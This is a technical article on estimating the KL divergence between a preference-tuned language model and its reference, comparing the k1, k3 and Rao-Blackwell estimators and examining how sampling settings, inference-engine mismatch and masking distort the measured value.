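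TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, includes a function called `k3_kl_token_estimate` that returns the unmodified k3 value for each token, using the same formula as the library's GRPO loss. According to the documentation, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution whose log-probabilities the user passes as `log_prob`. Swapping the policy and the reference in the toy model gives an average of 14.5 nats instead of 10.5. Because k3 is never negative, the sign doesn't reveal the mistake as it would in k1, where the swap would give −10.5. TorchRL's GRPO loss reports its comparison with the reference as `kl_to_ref`, separately from `kl_to_inference` and `kl_approx`.

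| Library and trainer | Formula for each token | Treatment of tokens | Logged name |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, PPO | k1 by default, k3 optional | Summed over each response in the penalty | `objective/kl` |
| TRL, GRPO | k3, the usual GRPO choice | Averaged over all tokens in the loss | `kl` |
| verl | k1, k2, capped k3 or absolute value | Left to the calling code | `actor/ppo_kl`, which does not use the reference |
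| TorchRL, GRPO | k3 | Left to the caller in the separate k3 function | `kl_to_ref` |

According to Shah and colleagues, OpenRLHF, another widely used library, has a `kl_estimator` setting that accepts k1 and a separate switch, `use_kl_loss`, that puts the penalty in the loss. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.utils* shows that the NeMo RL library applies k3 to each token without limits, in a function whose name refers to Schulman's note.

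An estimator's name in a configuration file therefore doesn't determine the scale of the logged number. Even two per-token averages of the same data can differ. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a total of 5 nats, and another has 190 tokens and a total of 19 nats. The mean per response is 12 nats. Dividing the combined total by all 200 tokens gives 0.12, and multiplying by the mean length of 100 recovers the 12. Averaging within each response first gives 0.5 and 0.1, which average to 0.3, and multiplying that by the mean length gives 30. The safest way to estimate a sequence-level KL is to save the per-token values, sum them within each response, and average the sums.

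### Unbiased values don't guarantee unbiased gradients

Much of the recent argument over k1, k2 and k3 concerns their use as training penalties, where the estimator's gradient matters as well as its value. Changing the policy's parameters affects the KL by changing both the estimator's value on a given response and how often the policy produces that response. If the loss includes the estimator averaged over sampled responses, automatic differentiation captures only the change in value. If the reward includes the estimator as a fixed number, training captures only the change in frequency.

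The gradient of k1 is the gradient of log π, which averages zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. In the loss, k1 therefore adds noise but no penalty on average. It gives the correct gradient on average when placed in the reward. k3 gives a biased gradient in either placement. In the loss, its gradient pushes each next-token distribution toward a lower forward KL, although its value estimates the reverse KL. Liu, Liu and colleagues likewise argue that implementations of methods such as GRPO may have been based on principles for estimating a value when a loss was needed. One of verl's options combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

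Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with either k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward produced better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. The gains on each kind of task differed too much between the two models to generalize from them.

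A finished DPO model's parameters are fixed, so measuring its KL divergence from the reference involves no gradient, and only the bias and variance of the estimate matter. The argument for k1 as a training penalty therefore doesn't favor it over per-token k3 for measurement.

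## Does using the full next-token distribution give a better estimate?

k1 and k3 use only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy happened to sample. At every position, though, both models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the KL between their next-token distributions can be computed exactly. Amini and colleagues proposed adding up these exact values along each sampled response. Their estimator usually has a lower variance than k1. For DPO models writing up to 256 tokens, however, the measured reduction is modest, and the paper's claim that the variance can never be higher is false.

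### The Rao-Blackwell estimator

Take a response y to a prompt x, and let h_t be the prefix at position t, as before. The estimate from this response is

RB(x,y) = Σ_t Σ_v π(v|h_t) · (log π(v|h_t) − log π_ref(v|h_t)).

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token, and the outer sum runs over the positions of the response. As with k1, we then average over responses and prompts. The name comes from Rao-Blackwellization, a general technique for reducing variance by replacing a random quantity with its average given some known information. Here, the estimator replaces the log-ratio of the next token with its average given the prefix.

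The estimator is unbiased because each inner sum is the next-token KL at a prefix sampled from the policy, and by the chain rule, the expected total of these KLs is the sequence-level KL.

The estimate also can't be negative, even for a single response, because each inner sum is a KL divergence. It is zero only if the two models have identical next-token distributions after every prefix of the response.

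In the toy model, the next-token KL is 0.1047 nats after every prefix. The Rao-Blackwell estimate is therefore 10.5 nats, the exact answer, for all three responses sampled earlier, whose k1 values were 13.4, 6.5 and 14.4. The estimator also avoids the problem that the suppressed token caused for per-token k3, because the exact sum at that position is 0.69 nats whether or not the policy samples that token.

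With real models the estimates still vary, because the exact sum removes only the noise from drawing one token after a given prefix. The prefixes and prompts are still random. Exact sums also cannot reveal a rare kind of response, such as the garbled strings in the earlier example, if the sample contains none.

### Computation, memory and top-k sums

The extra computation is small. To produce next-token probabilities, a network already calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, and each score takes one multiplication per dimension of the network's internal representation, often several thousand in total. The exact KL adds only a few operations per vocabulary token. Amini and colleagues conclude that the total running time, including sampling, grows at the same rate as for k1.

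Storing the full tables of log-probabilities for 512 responses of 256 tokens, with a vocabulary of 128,000, would take about 67 gigabytes per model in 32-bit numbers. Processing one response at a time takes about 130 megabytes per model, because each position can be reduced to a single number before moving on to the next response. The exact sum requires the full distributions, so it can't be computed using a service that returns log-probabilities only for the sampled tokens, although these are enough for k1 or k3.

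Training is more demanding, because computing gradients usually means holding the distributions in memory for longer. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, propose a cheaper version called top-k KL. At each position, it sums exactly over the k tokens that the sampling policy considers most likely, then draws one token z from the rest of the vocabulary, the tail. If the policy being measured is also the one that generated the responses, the value is

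Σ_{v in top k} π(v|h_t) · log(π(v|h_t)/π_ref(v|h_t)) + m_t · log(π(z|h_t)/π_ref(z|h_t)),

where m_t is the policy's total probability for the tail and z is drawn in proportion to the policy's probabilities there. Multiplying by m_t makes the second term an unbiased estimate of the missing part of the sum. Memory now grows with k instead of the size of the vocabulary. In exchange, the drawn token brings back some noise, and the estimate at a position can be negative.

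The tail contains little probability, but the errors from dropping it add up over a response. Suppose the tail has 1% of the policy's probability at each position and an average log-ratio of 1 nat. Leaving it out lowers the estimate by 0.01 nats per position, or 2.5 nats over a 250-token response. If the policy has instead reduced the probability of tail tokens, leaving them out makes the estimate too high.

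Zhang and Ba compared the two versions as training gradients in a synthetic setting. The version with the tail was more accurate only above a certain sample size. With fewer samples, its extra noise outweighed the bias from truncation. They suggest including the tail when k is small and considering truncation when k is large. The case for including the tail is stronger when measuring a finished model. An average over 512 responses of 256 tokens covers about 131,000 positions, so the noise from the drawn tokens mostly averages out, but the bias from dropping the tail does not shrink.

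### The test on a DPO-tuned GPT-2

Amini and colleagues tested the estimator on a GPT-2 model that already wrote IMDb-style film reviews. They used DPO to train it to write positive ones, with 5,000 examples from the IMDb training set. For each prompt, they sampled four responses and formed all six pairs. The preferred response in each pair was the one a sentiment classifier rated more likely to be positive. The reference was the model before DPO.

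Their prompts were the first two to eight tokens of each of 512 reviews from the evaluation set. They generated 4,000 responses per prompt, about two million in all, and divided them into repeated experiments with 1, 5 or 10 responses per prompt. They computed each estimator in every experiment. The table gives the mean in nats and the standard deviation across repetitions.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
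|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Whole-response k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Whole-response k3 with fitted λ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwell | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one response per prompt, the Rao-Blackwell estimator lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. This roughly halves the variance, so k1 would need about twice as many responses to match it.

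The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each distinct response by its probability under the policy divided by its chance of appearing in the sample. It performed the same as k1, as expected when responses almost never repeat, because the weights are then nearly equal. Fitting the coefficient λ of the k3 correction with 1,000 samples also gave no visible improvement over k1. This agrees with the toy model, in which the best λ for whole responses was almost zero.

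Amini and colleagues tested k3 on whole responses, but the RLHF libraries described earlier apply it to each token. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much the exact sum improves on per-token k3, which was far less noisy than k1 in the toy model.

### Why did k3 read low?

Whole-response k3 averaged 6.28 nats, about half a nat below the other estimators, even though it is unbiased in theory. Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability in computing r − 1, where r is the reference's probability for the response divided by the policy's. They say the variance is high because the policy occasionally generates a negative review that was much more likely before DPO, which makes r enormous.

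Those rare reviews could also explain the shortfall. This is an inference from the formula for k3, not an experimental result. On the same responses, the mean of k3 equals the mean of k1 plus the mean of r, minus one. A gap of 0.48 nats therefore means that r averaged 0.52 in the sample, although its true mean is one. The missing 0.48 could easily come from responses that were never sampled, even among two million.

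If the KL for a prompt is 12 nats and the log-ratios are normally distributed, half of the mean of r comes from responses that the policy produces about once in two million draws. A sample of 4,000 responses to that prompt will almost always miss them, so k3 will typically be about 0.9 nats too low.

Re and colleagues repeated the experiment, sampling in 32-bit precision, and k3 was still low, averaging 6.47 nats against 6.69 for k1. This makes rounding error a less likely explanation. Undersampling r can lower k3 by up to one nat, and both shortfalls are within that limit, at 0.22 nats for Re and colleagues and 0.48 for Amini and colleagues. Amini and colleagues may have used lower precision, however, so numerical error could have contributed to their larger gap.

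### Why the variance guarantee fails

The Rao-Blackwell estimator can have a higher variance than k1. Re and colleagues showed this with a small counterexample in October 2026, so the proof Amini and colleagues presented that its variance is never higher is wrong.

In the counterexample, every response has two tokens. The policy produces "ax" and "bx" with probability 1/2 each. The reference produces each of them with probability 1/4 and "bz" with probability 1/2. Both "ax" and "bx" are twice as likely under the policy as under the reference, so the log-ratio is always log 2 (0.693 nats). k1 therefore has zero variance and gives the exact KL from a single sample.

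The policy starts with a or b with equal probability, while the reference starts with a 1/4 of the time and b 3/4 of the time, so the exact sum for the KL at the first position is 0.144 nats. After a, both models give x probability 1, so the exact sum at the second position is 0. After b, the policy still gives x probability 1, but the reference gives it only 1/3, so the exact sum is log 3, or 1.099 nats.

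| Response | Token log-ratios | k1 | Exact next-token KLs | Rao-Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.693 + 0 | 0.693 | 0.144 + 0 | 0.144 |
| bx | −0.405 + 1.099 | 0.693 | 0.144 + 1.099 | 1.242 |

The Rao-Blackwell values still average 0.693, as they must, but their standard deviation is 0.55 nats. In k1, the low log-ratio of b exactly cancels the high log-ratio of the x that follows it. Replacing the first term with its average removes the low value that offset the high one.

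The Rao-Blackwell estimator can still have the higher variance when the policy gives "bz" a nonzero probability, as any ordinary network would. If the policy produces "bz" once in a thousand responses and "bx" correspondingly less often, k1 has a variance of 0.05 and the Rao-Blackwell estimator has a variance of 0.29.

The same mechanism can be written down for any pair of models. Let d_t be the exact next-token KL at position t, and let u_t be the sampled token's log-ratio minus d_t. For one response, k1 is Σ_t (d_t + u_t) and the Rao-Blackwell estimate is Σ_t d_t. After any prefix, u_t averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with everything that the prefix determines, including all earlier terms. It can still be correlated with later values of d, because the token chosen now affects what text comes next. The two variances are therefore related by

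Var(k1) = Var(RB) + Σ_t Var(u_t) + 2 · Σ_{t<s} Cov(u_t, d_s).

The middle term is the noise that averaging removes, and removing it can only lower the variance. The last term can be positive or negative. It is negative if tokens with unusually low log-ratios tend to lead to text to which the two models assign very different probabilities. If it is negative and larger in magnitude than the middle term, k1 has the lower variance, as in the counterexample, where the middle term is 0.30 and the last is −0.60.

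The published proof omits this term. It introduces an independent copy of the response for each position, which makes the terms of the sum independent. At the end it replaces the copies with a single response, as if this left the variance of the sum unchanged. Replacing a token's log-ratio with its average does reduce the variance at each position, so the usual Rao-Blackwellization guarantee holds for each position separately. It doesn't extend to the sum, because each average is conditioned on a different prefix.

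DPO could plausibly produce such negative correlations. A model trained to write positive reviews should rarely start with a criticism, so the tokens of a critical opening have low log-ratios. If the model does start that way, it may steer back toward praise much more strongly than the reference would, making the later next-token KLs large.

### How much does it help in practice?

Re and colleagues measured the variance of both estimators on several published models to find out how often this matters. Besides the GPT-2 pair, they compared Tülu-3, an 8-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO, with the supervised model it started from. They also used three successive versions of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter chat model, trained with another preference method, SPPO. The chat models generated 100 responses to each of 512 instructions from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

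The next table gives the Rao-Blackwell estimator's variance as a fraction of k1's. The last column shows how many responses k1 would need to match the variance of the Rao-Blackwell estimator with 100 responses. The ratio for GPT-2 at 50 tokens is calculated from the single-response standard deviations of 3.32 and 2.05 nats that Re and colleagues report in their repeat of the original experiment.

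| Policy and reference | Response limit (tokens) | Variance ratio | k1 responses equivalent to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 after and before DPO | 50 | 0.38 | 262 |
| GPT-2 after and before DPO | 256 | 0.86 | 116 |
| Tülu-3 after and before DPO | 256 | 0.77 | 130 |
| Gemma-2 after and before SPPO | 256 | 0.32 | 313 |
| Consecutive Gemma-2 versions | 256 | 0.06 to 0.11 | 910 to 1,670 |

Using the exact sum lowered the variance in every configuration, but by widely varying amounts. The reduction was largest when the two models were close together, both across configurations and across individual prompts. The exact sum is therefore most useful for tracking small changes between checkpoints, where k1's relative error is also largest.

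For the two DPO models at 256 tokens, the reduction was only 14% and 23%. For GPT-2, most of the advantage disappears when the limit rises from 50 to 256 tokens, even though the policy and reference stay the same. This is probably because, in longer responses, more of the variance comes from differences between the sampled prefixes and less from the draw of each token given its prefix.

These ratios also exclude variation between prompts. In the earlier plan of 512 prompts with one response each, a variance ratio of 0.77 lowers the overall standard error only from 0.28 to 0.26 nats, and a ratio of 0.32 would lower it to 0.21.

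Although the exact sum reduced variance on average, Re and colleagues found that it had higher variance than k1 on 63 of the 4,096 combinations of prompt and model pair, or 1.5%. Among the 512 Tülu-3 prompts the share was 12.3% (95% interval 9.6% to 15.2%), which is also 63, so all of the affected prompts must have come from Tülu-3. Each variance was estimated from only 100 responses, so some of these cases could be noise, but the problem clearly can occur with a DPO-tuned chat model.

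### Mixing the two estimators

The remedy that Re and colleagues propose is to combine k1 and the Rao-Blackwell estimator instead of choosing between them:

combined estimate = (1 − α) · k1 + α · RB.

Both parts are unbiased, so the combination is too for any fixed α. Setting α = 0 gives k1, and α = 1 gives the Rao-Blackwell estimator. The variance is smallest at

α* = Cov(k1, k1 − RB) / Var(k1 − RB),

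and at that value it can't exceed the variance of either estimator. In practice, α* is the slope of a regression of the k1 values on the differences between the two estimates, one point per response. In the two-token counterexample k1 is constant, so the slope is zero and the combination correctly ignores the exact sums.

Fitting α on the same responses used for the estimate can introduce a small bias. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the sample into parts, fitting α for each part using only the others, and averaging the resulting estimates. Responses to the same prompt, and prompts from the same source, should stay in the same part.

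Fitting α gave a modest improvement over using the exact sum alone. In the repeat of the GPT-2 experiment, the standard deviation for a single response fell from 2.05 to 1.90 nats. On the 63 prompts where the exact sum had done worse than k1, fitting α lowered the median variance ratio from 1.13 to 0.97 and brought the ratio below one for 65% of the prompts. The ratio stayed above one for the rest because α has to be estimated, and a poor estimate can cancel the theoretical advantage.

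The same pass through the models gives both k1 and the exact sum, so adding k1 takes almost no extra computation. Their difference should average zero, so it can be used to check the sampling, just like the difference between per-token k3 and k1.

### Effects on training

The argument for using exact sums in training is that they reduce the variance of the gradient. Amini and colleagues used RLHF to train the GPT-2 film-review model five times with the k1 KL gradient and five times with the Rao-Blackwell KL gradient. Rewards and final KL varied widely between the k1 runs, while the Rao-Blackwell runs consistently reached high rewards at a reasonable KL. They then trained 18 models with each gradient, varying β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the Rao-Blackwell gradient.

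That advantage may depend on how far the policy has moved from the reference. Re and colleagues tracked estimates of the KL gradient during a DPO run of the same kind of model. The Rao-Blackwell estimate had 35% of the k1 estimate's variance at step 50 and 92% at the final step, 938. They observed only one training run, but they also found smaller gains for models further apart when estimating the KL itself.

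Full-vocabulary losses are also used outside RLHF. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to match a copy of itself that has been shown a worked example. They derive a reverse-KL gradient that sums over the whole vocabulary at each position of the model's own responses. But they found that forward KL worked best in practice, so their method's success isn't evidence that an exact reverse-KL sum improves training.

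## How do temperature and other sampling settings change the number?

The k1 estimate is unbiased only when the responses are sampled from the policy. Lowering the temperature, removing unlikely tokens or forbidding early endings changes the sampling distribution, even though the weights stay the same. The sampler, written s, is the distribution that produced the responses. If s differs from the policy, the average log-ratio under s generally does not equal the KL between the policy and the reference, and it can be far below zero.

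### The average log-ratio under another sampler

For any response y, add and subtract log s(y|x):

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = (log s(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) − (log s(y|x) − log π(y|x)).

Averaging over responses from s turns each bracket into a KL divergence:

E_s[log-ratio] = KL(s‖π_ref) − KL(s‖π).

If s is the policy, the last term is zero and the result is the reverse KL. For any other sampler, the result is a difference between two divergences, and it is negative exactly when s is closer to the reference than to the policy, as measured by KL from s. Small samples can also give negative averages by chance, but those disappear as the sample grows. When s is not the policy, more responses only shrink the standard error around the wrong value.

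An extreme case is an inference server that never loaded the DPO weights. It samples from the reference, so the average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is −9.2 nats in the toy model. The same identity applies to stored responses from the preference data, which also weren't sampled from the policy.

### Three meanings of "KL at temperature T"

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then renormalizes. At T = 0.5, the toy policy's probabilities for A and B change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.692 and 0.308. The reference model's probabilities change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.941 and 0.059.

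A paper that generates responses at T = 0.5 and reports a "KL" could mean any of three quantities:

- **Untempered scoring:** responses come from the tempered policy, but the log-ratios use both models' original probabilities.
- **Both tempered:** the KL from the tempered policy to the reference at the same temperature.
- **Tempered policy only:** the KL from the tempered policy to the original reference.

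In untempered scoring, a script generates responses at a low temperature and then scores them under both models at temperature 1. The other two quantities are true divergences, which require dividing the logits by T before computing the relevant log-probabilities. The table gives all three for the toy model, in nats per response.

| Temperature | Untempered scoring | Both tempered | Tempered policy only |
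|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 18.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | −12.6 | 47.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 (greedy) | −28.8 | 0 | 22.3 |

By the identity, the untempered score is the tempered policy's distance from the reference minus its distance from the original policy. At T = 0.5, this is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4 nats. At T = 0.25, the tempered policy picks A 83.5% of the time, close to the reference's 80%, so it is only 0.4 nats from the reference but 13.0 from the original policy. An analyst with 512 responses would get about −12.6 nats, with a standard error of 0.16. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here A, which has a log-ratio of −0.288. Temperatures above 1 raise the score, to 15.3 nats at T = 2.

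Lowering the temperature of both models at first increases the KL because it exaggerates the differences between their token probabilities. The KL falls to zero under greedy decoding only because A is the most likely token in both models. If their most likely tokens differed at any position the greedy policy reaches, the KL would grow without limit as the temperature approached zero.

Either true divergence can be worth reporting. Tempering only the policy compares the text users receive at a given setting with the reference's original distribution, while tempering both models compares two systems deployed at the same setting. Neither is a substitute for the KL at temperature 1, which is the quantity in the objective behind DPO. Stating only that responses were "sampled at T = 0.5" doesn't identify which of the three was reported.

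This choice can also be accidental. Some inference engines return log-probabilities with the generated tokens, and these may be the original values or the values adjusted for temperature and truncation. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that version 1 of the vLLM engine did not return the adjusted probabilities used for sampling, and they patched it to do so. The slides *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch* list this problem as fixed. If a script takes the policy's log-probabilities from the engine but computes the reference's separately at temperature 1, switching from original to adjusted values changes the toy result at T = 0.5 from 1.4 to 3.2 nats. At temperature 1 without truncation, the original and adjusted values are the same.

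### Top-k, nucleus sampling and minimum length

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability is at least p. Both then rescale the surviving probabilities so that they add up to one. If the kept tokens had a total probability of m_t under the policy, the sampler gives each of them its original probability divided by m_t, and therefore

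KL(s‖π) = E_s[Σ_t log(1/m_t)].

With top-p = 0.95, m_t is at least 0.95, so the identity subtracts at most −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051 nats per token, or 12.8 nats over 250 tokens. Top-k sampling has no such general limit, because the k most likely tokens can have a small combined probability when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens. Truncation also changes KL(s‖π_ref), since the sampler no longer produces the unlikely tokens that may account for much of the divergence.

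Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL warns that top-k sampling can make the KL estimate negative. If the policy spreads its probability over more tokens than the reference does, its top tokens can be less likely than under the reference, but the sampler still selects them. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probability 0.45 each, the policy gives them 0.3 each, and both models divide the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions. The next-token KL is 0.31 nats, but with k = 2, every sampled token has a log-ratio of log(0.3/0.45), or −0.41.

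Truncating the reference as well doesn't solve the problem. If truncation keeps a token in the policy's distribution but removes it from the reference's, the reference gives that token zero probability and the KL is infinite.

The FAQ's other example is a forced minimum length. The generator ignores the end-of-sequence token until the response reaches the minimum, which again rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. Suppose that at some position the policy would stop with probability 0.5 and the reference with probability 0.01, and that both give the other tokens the same relative probabilities. Any token forced at that position has a log-ratio of log(0.5/0.99) = −0.68, and ten such positions contribute −6.8 nats. The values turn negative when the policy gives the end-of-sequence token a higher probability than the reference does. The FAQ wrongly attributes them to a policy that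 gives that token a very low probability and the others high ones. Such a policy makes the forced tokens more likely than the reference does, which raises their log-ratios.

In reinforcement learning, a negative KL estimate can distort training because the reward includes −β times the estimate. The policy can increase its reward by driving the estimate below zero, and Hugging Face notes that this can be easier than learning the intended task. A DPO run doesn't optimize the estimate, so a bad sampling setting only makes the measurement wrong.

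The FAQ recommends turning sampling on, setting top-p to 1 and top-k to 0, and disabling the minimum length. Recent reinforcement-learning defaults are similar. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and no top-k filter by default. Unsloth also offers min-p, which removes tokens whose probability is too small relative to that of the most likely token.

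The settings recommended for using a model often differ from temperature 1 without top-p. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 as the recommended settings for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The researchers used these settings to test benchmark accuracy, but generated new responses at temperature 1 without top-p before comparing probabilities. In the toy model, a temperature of 0.6 alone would reduce the average log-ratio from 10.5 to 4.3 nats.

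Defaults can come from a library, a serving engine or a configuration file distributed with the model, so it is safer to set every option explicitly. Repetition penalties and banned-word lists also need to be off, since they alter the probabilities before sampling.

Discarding responses after generation changes the sampler in the same way. In the earlier example, where one response in a thousand was garbled, filtering out the garbled text would lower the measured KL from 11.5 to 10.5 nats.

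### How k3 hides a sampling error

A strongly negative k1 at least shows that something is wrong, but k3 can't show this sign of a problem because it is never negative. Under greedy decoding, the toy model outputs A for every token. Each A adds 0.046 nats to k3, for a total of 4.6 nats per response. That would be plausible for a lightly tuned model, but the true KL is 10.5 nats and k1 is −28.8.

| Temperature | k1 | Per-token k3 | Difference, k3 − k1 |
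|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.25 | −12.6 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| 0 (greedy) | −28.8 | 4.6 | 33.3 |

PyTorch's documentation for TorchRL's k3 function warns that when the tokens come from another source, the result is still a nonnegative divergence but doesn't estimate the KL in either direction. The absolute log-ratio, an option in an older version of Hugging Face's PPO trainer, would hide the error even more by turning −28.8 into +28.8.

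Comparing k1 and k3 on the same responses, as described earlier, reveals the problem. At T = 0.5 in the toy model, both estimates are positive and neither looks obviously wrong, but with 512 responses the difference between them would be more than 40 standard errors above zero.

The Rao-Blackwell estimator is less sensitive to the sampler because only its prefixes come from the wrong distribution. In the toy model, it gives 10.5 nats even under greedy decoding.

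Real models can differ mainly on prefixes that the sampler doesn't reach. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses from a sampler that kept the initial weights. In two of three runs of one variant, the model collapsed, ending up less accurate than it started and writing answers of about 26 tokens. On the old sampler's prefixes, the next-token KL of these failed runs looked no different from that of runs still learning. The change was clear on the model's own responses, where tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001 accounted for about 90% of the sequence-level KL at the collapse, compared with at most 14% before.

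### Inference engines and training code

Even with temperature 1 and no truncation, the sampler can differ from the policy being scored. People usually generate responses with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which is built for speed, and compute log-probabilities with training code such as FSDP, Megatron or DeepSpeed. The two can give the same token different probabilities even when the weights are identical.

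Engines disagree mainly because of rounding. They add floating-point numbers in different orders, which can slightly change the sum. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists several sources of disagreement, including different attention algorithms, different ways of combining operations, and the inference engine's use of 8-bit numbers to store information about earlier tokens. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) adds batch shape and how the computation is divided among processors.

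Yao and colleagues compared vLLM with FSDP on Qwen2.5-32B and found tokens that had probability 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP. Such cases are rare. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in log-probability was small in each training batch of a Qwen3-1.7B run, but the largest differences approached 1 nat. It also shows a greedy response from Qwen3-8B in which the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training code gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

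Numerical precision matters a great deal. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 devotes more of them to range and fewer to precision. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement-learning system, reports that switching Qwen3-4B from BF16 to FP16 reduced the absolute log-probability difference between SGLang and Megatron by a factor of 7.7. Qi and colleagues compared whole responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the mismatch grew with response length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

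| Source | Model | Setting | Measured mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Relax* | Qwen3-4B | BF16 | Absolute log-probability difference of 0.0122 |
| *Relax* | Qwen3-4B | FP16 | Absolute log-probability difference of 0.0016 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B | BF16 engine | Below 0.001 nats per token |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B | 8-bit (FP8) engine | About 0.02 nats per token |
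| Jiang, citing Fireworks | GLM-5.2 | Not specified | KL of about 0.013 |

The table lists absolute differences, not KL values. Positive and negative rounding errors largely cancel in the KL, leaving about half their mean square when the errors are small. If the BF16 differences in *Relax* were normally distributed, they would correspond to a KL of about 0.0001 nats per token, or 0.03 nats over 250 tokens. Rare large errors can matter more. A 1-nat difference once every thousand tokens would add roughly another 0.0005 nats per token.

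For a dense model in BF16, engine mismatch is therefore probably small next to the several nats that separate a typical DPO model from its reference. The mismatch can be larger with an 8-bit engine. Li and colleagues limited responses to 377 tokens, and on long ones the summed difference between engine and training code was 8.9 nats, more than the KL of about 6.7 nats measured for the GPT-2 model after DPO.

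Mixture-of-experts models are also more vulnerable to rounding differences, because they send each token through a few selected subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny difference can change the selection. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that differences between the training and inference engines clustered tightly around zero for a dense model but had a heavy tail for a mixture-of-experts model. The tail grew heavier as the engines chose different experts at more layers.

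The choice of log-probabilities determines how much of the mismatch enters the KL estimate. If the policy's log-probabilities come from the engine and the reference's come from training code, the estimate measures the engine's distance from the reference, mismatch included, and would be positive even if the two models had the same weights. Scoring both models with the same code avoids this. The samples still come from the engine's distribution s, so the average is KL(s‖π_ref) − KL(s‖π), but if the rounding errors are unrelated to DPO's changes, the mismatch adds about equally to both terms and cancels.

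The mismatch can be removed entirely. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) obtained bit-for-bit identical probabilities from vLLM and FSDP, and Jiang aligned vLLM and Megatron, which made each training step 25% longer. Measuring a finished model seldom justifies that much engineering. Generating the responses in 32-bit precision is simpler but slower. Qi and colleagues found it nearly three times slower than 16-bit generation, which is too slow for large training runs but acceptable for a few hundred responses.

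The final arithmetic also needs 32 bits. Between 128 and 256, BF16 can represent only whole numbers, so storing a response's log-probability of about −200 in BF16 can change it by up to half a nat. Adding up the tokens' log-probabilities in BF16 is worse, because once the total reaches −200, adding another −0.3 leaves it unchanged.

### Masking and padding

Responses in a batch usually have different lengths, so software pads the shorter ones with extra tokens, and a mask marks which positions count toward the log-ratio. Hugging Face's recommended settings use the end-of-sequence token for padding, since many models have no separate padding token. The same token then marks both the end of a response and the padding after it, which makes it easy to mask the wrong positions.

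A mask that removes every padding token also removes the real end of the response. If the policy stops at that point with probability 0.9 and the reference with probability 0.3, the estimate loses 1.1 nats for that response. A mask that keeps every end-of-sequence token includes positions after the response has finished. Fifty padding positions with an average log-ratio of 0.1 would add 5 nats of error. The mask should keep the first end-of-sequence token the model generates and exclude everything after it.

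Including prompt tokens is also wrong. The policy didn't generate them, so their log-ratios can have either sign and don't average to a KL. Another common mistake is to shift the scores by one position, which gives each token its neighbor's probabilities. A useful test is to print each counted token with its two log-probabilities for a few responses and compare the list with the tokens the engine returned.

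### Measuring the reference against itself

A simple test of the whole procedure is to load the reference in the policy's place and change nothing else. The true KL is then zero. If the same code scores both copies on identical batches, every log-ratio, not just the average, should be zero or very nearly so. Anything larger means the two sides differ, such as in precision, prompt format, masking, or dropout (random noise used in training) left on for one copy.

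Testing the estimator on two identical models can't detect a wrong temperature, because the log-ratio is zero for every response, whatever the sampler. The test also misses masking errors that are the same for both copies.

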